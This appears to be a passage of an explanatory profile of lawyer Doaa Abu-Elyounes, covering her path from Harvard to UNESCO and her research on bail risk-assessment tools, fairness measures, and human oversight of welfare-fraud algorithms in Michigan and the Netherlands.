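# Doaa Abu-Elyounes: from Harvard Law School and the Berkman Klein Center to AI ethics at UNESCO

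## Who is Doaa Abu-Elyounes, and how did she come to work at UNESCO?

Doaa Abu-Elyounes is a lawyer who specialises in how governments use algorithms, especially the scoring tools and automated checks that courts and welfare offices use to make decisions about individuals. She holds a research doctorate from Harvard Law School and went from academic research to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, in Paris. The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre she has had ties to since 2017, describes her in an undated profile as UNESCO's programme specialist for the ethics of artificial intelligence. Her name also appears as Doaa Abu Elyounes and Doa A. Elyounes.

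According to the same profile, she leads the implementation of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence ("the Recommendation"). UNESCO's 193 member states adopted it in November 2021, and UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) describes it as the first global instrument of its kind.

Abu-Elyounes's path is interesting because few of the many legal scholars who write about how governments should control their algorithms then take a job in which they have to get governments to do it. Her research also fits the job unusually well. According to the Center's profile, she studies how general principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability can take on meaning in a particular policy domain. A text that 193 states have adopted raises the same problem on a much larger scale, since "fairness" has to mean something usable in a bail court in one country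 and a benefits office in another.

### Haifa, Jerusalem and Harvard

She studied law at the University of Haifa in Israel. Harvard Law School's *Doaa Abu Elyounes*, an entry in its list of doctoral students, lists a first law degree (LL.B.) from 2008 to 2012 and a master's degree (LL.M.) in Law and Technology from 2011 to 2012. She was already interested in technology, although the only publication in the entry, a 2013 article in Hebrew, is about an amendment to Israel's Cooperative Associations Act.

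After law school, she clerked at the Supreme Court of Israel, doing legal research for the court, and advised the Director General of the Ministry of Justice, the civil servant who runs the ministry. Neither job is dated, but both most likely fall between 2012 and 2015. CopyrightX's *Doaa Abu-Elyounes*, a short biography from her doctoral years, places them after law school, and Harvard places her in Massachusetts from 2015. She held both jobs before she began to study the software that courts and ministries buy.

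In 2015 she came to Harvard on a Fulbright grant, a US government exchange scholarship, and spent her first year in the law school's LL.M. programme. Her CopyrightX biography lists the degree as completed. Harvard Law School, which awards the degree, gives the more exact description: "requirements fulfilled, degree waived". She did the work but did not take the degree, so her only LL.M. is from Haifa.

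Abu-Elyounes was a Graduate Program Fellow at Harvard Law School from 2016 to 2017 and received her S.J.D. (Doctor of Juridical Science) in 2021. The S.J.D. is a research doctorate for people who already have law degrees, unlike the J.D., the three-year professional degree that most American lawyers hold. S.J.D. students write a dissertation under a small committee of professors, and many go on to teach.

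Three scholars supervised her, each for one field:

- Yochai Benkler of Harvard Law School, the principal supervisor, for internet law and privacy.
- Carol Steiker, also of Harvard Law School, for the changes that big data brings to criminal law.
- Niva Elkin-Koren of the University of Haifa, for law enforcement by algorithm and internet governance.

Elkin-Koren had ties to both parts of this education. She taught at the university where Abu-Elyounes had trained and was a faculty associate of the Berkman Klein Center.

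Her dissertation project began broader than the work she published. Harvard's description of the dissertation, *Policing and Prosecution in the Era of Big Data*, dates from March 2017, four years before the degree, so it is best read as a plan. It covers predictive policing, social media surveillance and the algorithms used in courts, and proposes that the law should allow different data techniques for different crimes. Within months she had narrowed her focus to the courts.

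### The fellowship at the Berkman Klein Center

The Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which studies how digital technology and society affect each other, named Abu-Elyounes one of twenty incoming fellows for 2017–2018. She was to focus on "algorithmic accountability and governance of AI in criminal justice". The other incoming fellows included a prosecutor from Taiwan, a cryptographer, a journalist from *Wired* and an artist who worked on public space. Fellows worked mainly in Cambridge, Massachusetts, alongside the Center's staff and professors.

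Abu-Elyounes arrived at a good time. According to its report on the 2016–2017 academic year, the Berkman Klein Center ended that year by launching a large research initiative on the ethics and governance of AI, which it ran with the MIT Media Lab, a nearby technology research laboratory. Criminal justice was one of the first subjects that people in the initiative addressed publicly.

On 9 November 2017, eleven researchers from Harvard and MIT, most of them involved in the initiative, wrote *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017) in response to a bill that the state senate had passed two weeks earlier. The bill would have required the state's pretrial services to build or choose a risk assessment tool, a scoring method that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Judges would have used the score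 when deciding whether to release or detain a defendant before trial.

The signatories accepted that such tools might in some cases do better than existing practice, but they thought the bill cursory and asked the state to study the matter before mandating anything. They wanted rules for "proxy variables", facts such as housing status that can stand in for race or class even when a tool leaves race out. They wanted each jurisdiction to check a tool's predictions against what its own defendants went on to do. They also wanted judges to be trained in what a score means, because where to draw the line for "high risk" is "a matter of policy, not math". They asked that tools distinguish between kinds of risk, such as the risk that someone will miss a hearing because of mental illness and the risk that someone will commit a violent crime. Finally, they asked that a vendor's trade secrets not keep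 the state from auditing what it had bought.

Abu-Elyounes did not sign the letter, but within weeks she gave a talk on bail algorithms that included two of the same demands: local validation and separate scores for flight risk and danger to the public. The talk was part of a weekly AI series that the Center and the Media Lab ran together. The writer David Weinberger posted notes on it on 2 December (Joho the Blog, 2017). He typed them during the talk and warned readers that he was paraphrasing badly, so they are a more reliable guide to her general argument than to her wording. The overlap suggests that these researchers were discussing the same ideas, but it doesn't show who influenced whom.

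At the talk, Abu-Elyounes said she had started with bail, out of everything in the 2017 plan, because it is the beginning of the process. In a short interview for the Berkman Klein Center's *#FellowFriday! Get to know the 2017-2018 Fellows*, published that December, she similarly called it the first stage at which defendants encounter a judge, who must keep them in jail until the trial ends or release them, with or without conditions. She added that the tools then in use relied on regression, and that she was trying to estimate how artificial intelligence would affect them.

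### Regression and machine learning

That last remark rests on a technical distinction that runs through her early work.

A regression-based tool adds up a fixed set of weighted factors. Its makers take the files of past defendants and note a few facts about each one, such as an earlier missed court date or a pending charge, together with what the person did after release. They then estimate how much weight each fact deserves. In a common version, logistic regression, the tool adds the weights into a sum *s* and converts the sum into a probability:

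*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every defendant starts at −2, an earlier missed court date adds 1, and a pending charge adds 0.5. A defendant with neither has *s* = −2, or a 12% chance of missing court, while a defendant with both has *s* = −0.5, or a 38% chance. The weights are the same for everybody and fit on one sheet of paper. A defence lawyer who can get the sheet can see how much the missed court date added to the client's score.

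With machine learning, the program looks for the pattern itself, often across many more facts. It may find that a missed court date matters a great deal for a 20-year-old defendant who has moved twice, but hardly at all for a 50-year-old. It may combine thousands of such conditional rules, so a missed court date no longer has a single weight, and the score can't be worked out on a sheet of paper. The benefit, if there is one, is greater accuracy. Regression also learns its weights from data and is often called machine learning, so the distinction is partly a convention. For a court, the practical question is whether a person can read and check the rule.

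According to Joho the Blog, Abu-Elyounes used film reviews to explain the trade-off in her talk. If people pick out the words that mark a review as positive, a program that looks for those words classifies about 60% of reviews correctly. If people only label whole reviews as positive or negative and the program learns the difference from those labels, it reaches 80%, but nobody may be able to explain how. The example fits bail tools only loosely, because a list of hand-picked words is cruder than a regression, but it does show the risk she saw that a court might get better predictions and lose the reasons for them.

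### From Cambridge to Paris

After her fellowship year, the Berkman Klein Center (2019) listed her among its returning affiliates for 2019–2020. Affiliates take part from institutions around the world, whereas fellows mostly work on site, so the new status is consistent with her leaving Cambridge but does not prove that she left. While she was a doctoral student and fellow, she also taught for CopyrightX, a copyright law course that Harvard Law School and the Center host.

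Her publications from this time broadened in the same way. *Bail or Jail?* (Abu Elyounes, 2020) expanded the subject of the 2017 talk into a long law review article. By her count, the criminal justice system was then using about sixty risk assessment tools. A second article that year dealt with definitions of fairness. By February 2021 her attention had moved towards welfare, and that month she wrote for the Center's online collection about the resignation of the Dutch government, which she took as a lesson in why states must supervise their algorithms.

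She received her doctorate in 2021, and the first firm date for her connection to Paris is from the same year. On 9 November 2021, she spoke at an online conference on AI in consumer finance. On the title slide of her talk, *Algorithmic Fairness and Algorithmic Explainability in Finance* (Abu Elyounes, 2021), she did not list UNESCO among her affiliations, which were the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard Law School and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, one of France's most selective state schools.

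Two weeks later, on 23 November, UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation, according to its published text (*Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). If the slide lists all her posts, she joined UNESCO after 9 November 2021 and had no staff role in most of the drafting. This is the most likely reading, but academics who also work for an international body sometimes speak under their university's name alone, and the slide doesn't show whether she had advised UNESCO in some other capacity.

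The latest date she could have joined UNESCO is harder to establish. WISE's *Doaa Abu-Elyounes*, a speaker's biography from an education organisation in Qatar, describes her as working at UNESCO on the ethics of AI while she was still a postdoctoral researcher at the École Normale Supérieure. (Its heading wrongly calls the school "École Supérieure de Paris", but the text has the correct name.) So the two posts overlapped, or one followed directly after the other. The biography is undated, and no dated announcement confirms when she moved. Postdoctoral posts seldom last more than a few years, so she probably moved fairly soon after the November slides.

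Before joining UNESCO, she advised the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on regulating AI and, according to the Berkman Klein Center, helped shape its work on the subject. The OECD, which like UNESCO is based in Paris, compares and coordinates the policies of its mostly wealthy member states. This consulting seems to connect her law review articles to her work at UNESCO, since it would have shown her how officials from many countries negotiate wording that a scholar could choose alone. The Center doesn't say when she did it or how she got either job.

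The same profile also lists her as an adjunct professor at the École Normale Supérieure Paris-Saclay. This is a separate school from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris named on her slides, and has its own campus south-west of the city. She probably held posts at both, first as a researcher in Paris and later as a part-time teacher at Paris-Saclay while working at UNESCO. Both biographies that place her at UNESCO are undated, so it is unconfirmed whether she still held that post in late 2026.

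## What did she argue about bail algorithms and fairness?

In the 2017 dissertation plan on her Harvard Law School page, Abu-Elyounes argued that one rule should not govern every use of data, an idea she returned to in later articles. She accepted that more data helps the police prevent and solve crimes, but warned that careless sorting could do disproportionate harm and reinforce the system's existing problems. She argued that the state should not treat terrorism like possession of drugs for personal use, or child kidnapping like speeding, and thought the existing rules were too broad and unclear to draw such distinctions.

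No public record confirms the title or contents of the dissertation she submitted, so her published work is a better guide to what she came to think.

### Home or jail before trial

Judges who decide whether to jail a defendant before trial are not deciding guilt, because the law presumes the defendant innocent. In most of the United States, they weigh the risks that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, which are the two risks that the tools estimate. They can also set money bail, a sum that the defendant must pay to be released.

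In *Who decides?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, McKay (2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in August 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. McKay points out that judges find out when a released defendant disappears, but not whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Seeing only one kind of mistake may push judges towards jail.

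Risk assessment tools are supposed to help with the prediction. From 2011 to 2013, Kentucky used a sheet of twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two, and a prior felony conviction added one. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. A single old felony conviction could move a defendant from moderate to high. The judge saw only the category.

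### Seven tools compared

In *Bail or Jail?* (2020), Abu Elyounes examined the seven most common pretrial tools. Five used traditional regression and two had a machine-learning component. She found more similarities than differences between the two kinds, and thought calling them all "AI" gave the false impression that robots were pushing judges out of the courts. She did not want tools to replace judges.

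The finding is based on the tools of the time, and the two with a machine-learning component are too small a sample to show much about what a more powerful model could do. She expected machine learning to give more personal scores because it can "zoom in" on the details of a case. Still, how well a tool works depends largely on the choice of questions and the quality of the records, which come before the statistics, so she addressed her recommendations to both kinds of tool.

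One of them was to describe each factor in detail and allow several answers instead of a yes or no. Kentucky's sheet, which lacked this detail, gave the same two points to somebody who had stopped drinking ten years earlier and to somebody who used heroin every day.

In a 2017 talk, paraphrased on Joho the Blog, she compared four tools: the federal Pretrial Risk Assessment, the Public Safety Assessment, and one each from Virginia and Colorado. She called poor data the biggest problem for jurisdictions that use such tools. She did not object to jurisdictions borrowing a tool, since building one is expensive, but she wanted each to test it on its own population. As far as she knew, nobody had done this for the federal tool, which dated from 2009. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* gives a reason for her concern: a tool loses accuracy when it is moved to a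 place with different laws, practices and people, an effect called "predictive shrinkage".

She also wanted separate scores for flight and danger, which only the Public Safety Assessment provided. A court can take away a defendant's passport to make fleeing harder, but that doesn't stop the defendant from hurting a neighbour. She wanted to go further and distinguish defendants who run away from those who miss court because they can't afford the journey, and she suggested giving the second group a Metro card.

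These changes are meant to repair the tools, but some critics thought they couldn't be repaired. In *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), published the same year as her article, the Pretrial Justice Institute argued that the tools perpetuate racism because developers build them from biased data, and that the tools cannot accurately predict who will flee or commit a violent crime.

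### Explanation and disclosure

At the talk, the blog's author asked her whether a court needs to explain its decisions for people to trust them. She answered that if the factors are few and known, and the tool is much more accurate than a manual system, perhaps courts don't always have to explain how the tool reached a score. Pretrial hearings are short, and judges seldom explain themselves anyway. When he asked about a defendant who feels that someone else was treated better, she replied that no two cases are identical and the law does not guarantee perfectly comparable results.

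Holding the algorithm to the standard that judges actually meet is fair, but that standard is low. A defendant who knows only the list of factors can't tell which of them decided the outcome, or whether an error in the file did.

She thought private companies should disclose the factors their tools use, at least to the government. She was unsure about an "FDA for algorithms", modelled on the agency that approves medicines in the United States, and she admitted that others would call her too optimistic about the government. Three of the four tools she studied had been developed in house, so she may have underestimated the problem of secrecy. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, report that most of the tools state governments use come from private companies. They cite a 2021 federal case in New York in which the owners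 of COMPAS, a commercial tool, placed strict confidentiality limits on the expert witness who examined it. Disclosure to the government alone would not help a defendant whose expert faced such limits.

### How well judges use the scores

In the talk she also cited research by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an algorithm appeared to be both more accurate and less biased than judges. The blog wrongly gives their result as a 25% cut in violent crime. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City to train and test a machine-learning program. They simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk. If the city had released as many defendants as the judges did, 24.7% fewer would have failed to appear in court. With the same rate of failures to appear, the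 city could have jailed 41.8% fewer people.

The confusion probably arose because the paper uses "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear, the only risk New York judges were supposed to consider. Other crimes also fell, by 11.1%, according to *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a summary from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues estimated this in their simulation from the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released. Those estimates would be misleading if judges had noticed warning signs that were missing from the files, so the researchers also compared strict and lenient judges who heard similar cases. If judges ranked risk well, a somewhat stricter judge would jail the riskiest of the people whom the most lenient judges released. Only about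 a third of the extra detainees came from that high-risk group, which makes it less plausible that the judges had private knowledge that the program lacked.

None of this contradicts *Bail or Jail?*, because the study compared an algorithm with judges rather than with a regression-based tool. Kleinberg and colleagues also shared her view of the judge's role and expected courts to use predictions as decision aids.

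Later evidence weighs somewhat against that view. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. For each judge, they estimated how much misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and generally on racial fairness too. They seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked, while the weaker judges overreacted to events such as the violent arrest of an unrelated defendant.

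So accuracy is a reason to keep only a minority of judges in charge. Judges can also hear the defendant and answer for the decision, but keeping the other judges in charge for those reasons means more missed court dates or needless detention.

The way advice is given also affects judges' decisions. McKay describes economist Alex Albright's study of a June 2011 Kentucky law that recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The scoring did not change. Before the law, 90% of cases fell into those two categories, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32% of them. Afterwards, lenient decisions rose by 50% for defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk, and did not change for those just above it. Albright thinks the law let judges share the blame for a release that went wrong. Her study supports another point Abu-Elyounes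 made in her talk, that policymakers should define more strictly where to draw the line.

Judges may also interpret the same information differently for different defendants. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* reports an experiment in which judges read short descriptions of invented defendants, some with a risk estimate. The estimate lowered the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for poorer ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. The cases were hypothetical, but the results show that a tool with fair scores could still lead to unfair decisions.

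### Three families of fairness

In her second 2020 article, *Contextual Fairness*, Abu Elyounes examines what makes a score fair. She later applied the article's approach to lending in slides for the 2021 conference on consumer finance. In them, she sorts definitions of fairness into three categories and pairs each with a legal idea.

**Individual fairness** compares one person with another. The simplest version leaves race out of the data. She pairs it with colour-blindness, a reading of the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of "equal protection of the laws", and concludes that the approach failed in both law and computing. The usual explanation is that proxies for race, such as an address, remain in the data. A more demanding version requires that similar people get similar outcomes. Mathematically, the distance between two people's outcomes must not exceed the distance between the people.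 Somebody has to define that distance, which means deciding, for example, whether a defendant with a job and one missed court date is similar to a defendant with neither.

**Group fairness** compares statistics across groups. She equates it in law with affirmative action, the practice of taking group membership into account to help a disadvantaged group. Her main versions are:

- Decoupling, which uses a separate algorithm for each group, as COMPAS does for men and women.
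- Statistical parity, which requires that the same share of each group receive an outcome. It ignores differences in the base rate, the share of a group in which the predicted event happens. A conditional version makes the comparison among people who share some relevant factor.
- Equal opportunity, which requires that people who qualify for a desirable outcome have the same chance of getting it in every group.
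- Equalized odds, which requires that false positives and false negatives be equally common in every group.
- Calibration, which requires that a given score mean the same probability in every group. She considers it important for trust in the algorithm.

**Causal reasoning** allows a decision to use only factors that directly cause the outcome. Under a related test, counterfactual fairness, a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. She connects both with due process, the right to a fair procedure, which is at risk when a decision is based on a correlation that nobody can explain.

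### Why the measures conflict

An example with invented numbers shows why a court can't simply adopt the whole list. There are two groups of 1,000 defendants. If released, 500 people in the first group will reoffend, a base rate of 50%, and 200 in the second will, a base rate of 20%. In both groups the tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of its flags are correct. It therefore flags 500 people in the first group, 200 of them wrongly, and 200 in the second, 80 wrongly. The court jails everyone who is flagged and releases everyone else, and release is the desirable outcome.

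| Measure | What must be equal | First group | Second group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share released | 50% | 80% | Fails |
| Equal opportunity | Share released among those who would not reoffend | 60% | 90% | Fails |
| Equalized odds | Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 40% | 10% | Fails |
| | Share of reoffenders missed | 40% | 40% | Holds on this half only |
| Calibration | Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% | Holds for flags |
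| | Share of unflagged people who reoffend | 40% | 10% | Fails |

Flagged defendants are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, so the developer can defend the tool as even-handed. But a harmless defendant in the first group is four times as likely to go to jail as one in the second. The calibration is also only partial, because unflagged defendants reoffend at very different rates in the two groups. Whether the tool satisfies equal opportunity depends on the choice of label. If equal opportunity referred to catching reoffenders instead of releasing harmless people, the tool would pass, because it flags 60% of reoffenders in both groups.

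Her slides cite Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction* (2017) for the general result. Let *p* be the base rate, *t* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and *v* the share of flags that are correct. The share of non-reoffenders with a wrong flag is then:

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *t*

With *v* and *t* both at 60%, the last two terms multiply to 0.4. The first term is 1 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, so the tool wrongly flags 40% of harmless people in the first group and 10% in the second. If *v* and *t* are the same in both groups and the base rates differ, these rates must also differ unless the tool makes no wrong flags. A developer could equalize them by flagging 320 harmless people in the second group instead of 80, but then only 27% of the flags in that group would be correct, and 240 more harmless people would be jailed.

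### Who chooses?

Since no tool can satisfy every measure of fairness, she argues that the domain should guide the choice. In lending, she contrasts a utilitarian approach, which protects banks from failure, with an egalitarian one, which gives everyone equal access to credit. The harms are different in bail, where a false positive puts a person in jail and a false negative may leave someone a victim of crime. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) shows that research has moved in her direction, with papers on fairness in a particular domain rising from 12% of the total in 2016 to 28% in 2023. Legal authors were much more likely than computer scientists to take this approach.

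Someone still has to make the choice within each domain, though. In her slides, she asks developers to clarify their approach to fairness and policymakers to clarify the law and audit the results, which leaves open who decides when they disagree. *Fairness in AI* (2024) gives the decision to domain experts working with supervisory and auditing authorities. In *Fair-Enough AI* (2025), Bambauer and Zarsky complain that many policy documents avoid setting priorities but criticise tools for whatever kind of unfairness remains. They advise developers to make the trade-offs as consciously as the context allows. This may be the best a company can do without clear rules, but the case for having the legislature decide is much stronger for bail tools, because they help the state jail people.

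Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose a looser version of group fairness for the criminal courts. They weight each kind of error, minimise the weighted total, and allow a small difference in false negative rates between groups. Somebody has to set the weights, which makes the ethical choice visible but doesn't settle it. If a false negative means a reoffender whom the tool misses, the invented tool above already passes their test, because its false negative rate is 40% in both groups, yet it still wrongly flags people in the first group four times as often.

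### The law narrows the choice

Her link between group fairness and affirmative action has mattered more as American courts have become more hostile to affirmative action. Ho and Xiang (2020) reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Affirmative Algorithms*. They predicted that courts would probably treat many fairness techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action", and warned that the case law rejects fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues instead that lawyers should first ask whether a technique discriminates against anyone at all, because the law already accepts some forms of race-consciousness. On that view, she conceded too much by starting from affirmative action.

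Nguyen and colleagues also complicate her pairing, finding that the Supreme Court has connected equal protection with both individuals and groups. In 1920 it required the states to treat "all persons similarly situated" alike, and in 1976 it called disproportionate impact "not irrelevant". The second phrase is weak support for group fairness, since the Court also held that unequal impact alone does not make a law invalid. But the cases suggest that her one-to-one match is a simplification. Nguyen and colleagues would instead have auditors set priorities according to how strictly courts scrutinise the use of each characteristic, such as race or sex.

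By 2026 the legal options had narrowed further. Banks (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, sees the Supreme Court's growing embrace of colour-blindness as a threat even to voluntary efforts to make AI racially fair. Banks also cites a June 2026 Justice Department opinion that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, does not cover disparate impact, in which neutral rules hurt one group more than others. The opinion bears directly on the subject of Abu-Elyounes's slides. She had rejected colour-blindness as a failure, but in the United States it may now limit the choice of fairness measure in every domain.

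A deeper objection would apply even if the law allowed every measure. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Ben Green argues that mathematical definitions overlook the context and philosophical meaning of fairness, and calls for a move from "formal" to "substantive" fairness. The worked example takes the base rates of 50% and 20% as given. If they come from arrest records, part of the gap may reflect where the police patrol, and part may reflect poverty or poor housing. Choosing the right measure for the domain would not change any of that. Her best reply is the Metro card, because it makes it easier for a poor defendant to get to court, which a prediction alone does not do.

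## What did she conclude about human oversight of welfare-fraud algorithms?

Abu-Elyounes wanted bail tools to assist judges rather than replace them, but a person can work alongside an algorithm and still have little say in the result. In *Computer Says No!* (Elyounes, 2021), an article for a Vanderbilt University law journal, she asked what a "human in the loop" should do in welfare offices. The phrase means a person who takes part in, or can change, a decision that an algorithm helps to make. She thought scholars had paid too little attention to this role, and she compared two systems for detecting welfare fraud, one in Michigan and one in the Netherlands.

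### Discretion at street level

The article is about street-level bureaucrats, public employees who apply rules to individual people and have some discretion in doing so. The University of Michigan's *Built by humans, ruled by computers* (2019) describes a fraud finding made without any employee looking at the file. In 2014, Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, calculated that the state had overpaid a claimant named Russell by $4,300 and classified the overpayment as fraud. The state's 400% penalty added $17,200, and interest brought the bill to about $22,000. The system then took more than $10,000 from his tax refunds, and he learned of the finding only when his 2015 refund disappeared.

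An official with discretion could have phoned Russell, checked his answers against other records and decided whether he had lied. The last step matters most because welfare fraud generally means an intentional misstatement or omission, as Gilman (2026) explains in *Code and Consequences*. An honest mistake can leave the same discrepancy in a file as a lie.

Discretion can also make treatment unequal, since one official may be kind and the next prejudiced. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes a dilemma for street-level bureaucrats, who have to treat everyone alike by following rules but also respond to each person's circumstances. Algorithms appeal to governments partly because governments expect them to be consistent.

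Abu-Elyounes considers human discretion more meaningful when the human has a well-defined role in the decision. According to Green, policies that call for "meaningful" oversight suggest three further conditions: the reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its advice.

### Michigan: software that found fraud and collected the money

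Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013 at a cost of $47 million. It also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit. Gilman describes how a case then proceeded:

1. The software searched the previous six years of claims for discrepancies.
2. When it found one, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. The agency did not email, write or phone. Many of these people no longer claimed benefits and had no reason to log in.
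3. If the claimant did not reply, or chose certain answers, the software recorded a finding of fraud.
4. Benefits stopped immediately and penalties began. The agency's letter demanding repayment did not give the facts behind the finding, and often went to the wrong address.
5. The claimant had thirty days to appeal, but most people found out too late. The agency seized tax refunds and part of people's wages.

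Some of these details come from a 2019 appeals court opinion that quotes the claimants' complaint. The central step is better supported. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later ruling in the same case, failing to return the questionnaire led to a fraud finding.

MiDAS also miscalculated income by spreading a claimant's earnings evenly over a quarter, including weeks without work. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income for the other eight, the software would assign $500 to every week and treat those eight reports as false.

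Abu-Elyounes called the algorithm "draconian" and concluded that it left street-level bureaucrats little discretion. She proposed limiting its use to a few parts of the detection and investigation process. The obvious way to do this would be to let software look for discrepancies and leave people to judge intent, stop benefits and collect debts.

She blamed the lack of human reviewers, but also poor technical design and the social and political context. The Michigan record supports her on the last two. The agency had transferred data badly from its old system, so even a careful reviewer might have worked from incorrect records. It had also dismissed its investigators while penalty collections rose from $3 million a year to $69 million. Restoring human review at step 3 would not have corrected the records or removed the 400% penalty.

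### Did human involvement reduce the errors?

Michigan later reviewed its fraud findings. It found that 85% of the 40,195 cases the algorithm had decided alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 cases with some human involvement. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong, or 70%. The 93% figure that Gilman and many others give comes from an earlier audit of about 22,000 findings that MiDAS made, so it does not describe the cases with human involvement.

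The drop from 85% to 44% may reflect differences between the cases rather than the effect of having a human in the loop, because nobody assigned the cases at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraud findings were wrong 90% of the time when the claimant had not answered the questionnaire and 40% of the time when the claimant had, whether or not an employee was involved. If the questionnaire went unanswered in 90% of the algorithm-only cases and 8% of the others, the error rates would be 85% and 44%, even though the employees had made no difference.

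Human review probably helped somewhat, because the automated rule was so crude, but these figures don't show how much. They also cover only people the state had accused, so they don't measure the fraud it missed. They do show that "some human involvement" was a poor safeguard. An agency that is wrong in 44% of its fraud findings should not collect fourfold penalties on them.

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. In 2017 the legislature required human involvement, and the state refunded $20.8 million. A class action against the agency ended in 2024 with a $20 million settlement, more than a decade after MiDAS began. Another class action, for people who had to repay money before their appeals were over, led to a proposed $55 million settlement.

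### The Netherlands: software that chose whom to investigate

The Dutch system in *Computer Says No!* belonged to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment. It was almost certainly SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication"), since the ministry and the purpose match, though the article's abstract does not name it. The software gathered and analysed data to detect several kinds of welfare fraud. Human examiners then investigated, and unlike MiDAS, the software could not stop anyone's benefits.

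Abu-Elyounes judged this system better than Michigan's. The examiners had more discretion, and their discretion was more meaningful because they had a defined decision to make. But she noticed that in practice the algorithm determined whom they investigated, and she wanted people to oversee more of the key decisions.

An examiner can clear an innocent person whom the software selected, but never sees the people it left out. If the software mostly selected residents of poor districts, the state would investigate the poor far more than anyone else, even if examiners judged every file correctly.

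In February 2020, before her article appeared, the District Court of The Hague ruled that SyRI conflicted with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges also saw a risk of discrimination and criticised the secrecy around the system, DutchNews.nl (2020) reported. The mayor of Rotterdam had stopped an experiment with SyRI in one neighbourhood the previous summer because it "went too far". It was unclear whether the system had caught any fraud in the four other areas that used it.

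The government did not appeal, and SyRI went out of use even though human examiners reviewed its results at the end of the process. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) stresses that the ruling concerned SyRI alone and that the exact technology remains unknown. Because the method was secret, it is hard to know how freely examiners could judge its results, which somewhat weakens her favourable comparison with Michigan. Some members of parliament later regretted passing the SyRI legislation without debate, which fits her argument about political causes.

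### The childcare benefits affair and her op-ed

Less than a year after the SyRI ruling, the Dutch government resigned over a different system. The tax authorities, not the social affairs ministry, used this one from 2013 to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Gilman reports that the algorithm associated low income and ethnic minority background with a higher risk of fraud. The authorities accused as many as 30,000 parents and made them repay benefits and pay fines, often thousands of euros. Parents had to prove their innocence without learning what they had supposedly done wrong. Officials hid information about the system and misled parliament.

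The two Dutch cases are easy to confuse because legal scholars have compared both with Michigan's MiDAS system. Ranchordas (2022), in *Empathy in Digital Administrative States*, compares MiDAS with the childcare affair, which brought down a cabinet. Abu-Elyounes's article compares it with the ministry's SyRI system, which a court ended.

She wrote about the childcare affair in *Why the resignation of the Dutch government is a good reminder*, an op-ed for the Israeli business newspaper *Globes*. It first appeared in Hebrew, and the Berkman Klein Center's collection dates the English version to 10 February 2021, within a month of the resignation. She demanded "high standards of transparency and supervision" for algorithms that affect people's lives, so that the public could hold responsible both the people who built an algorithm and those who decided to adopt it. This goes further than asking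 for a human in the loop, because it would make the minister and the supplier accountable as well as the clerk.

The Netherlands has since moved in that direction. In December 2022 its government launched a public Algorithm Register to explain how its agencies use algorithms and with what results. In July 2026 a technical agreement set out practical steps for organisations to manage bias in profiling algorithms, and that October the government published audit research on how well the register works.

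### Green's objection

Green doubts that better-designed human oversight can do what Abu-Elyounes and many governments want from it, though he does not cite her article. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents he examined, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 ask for "meaningful" human input.

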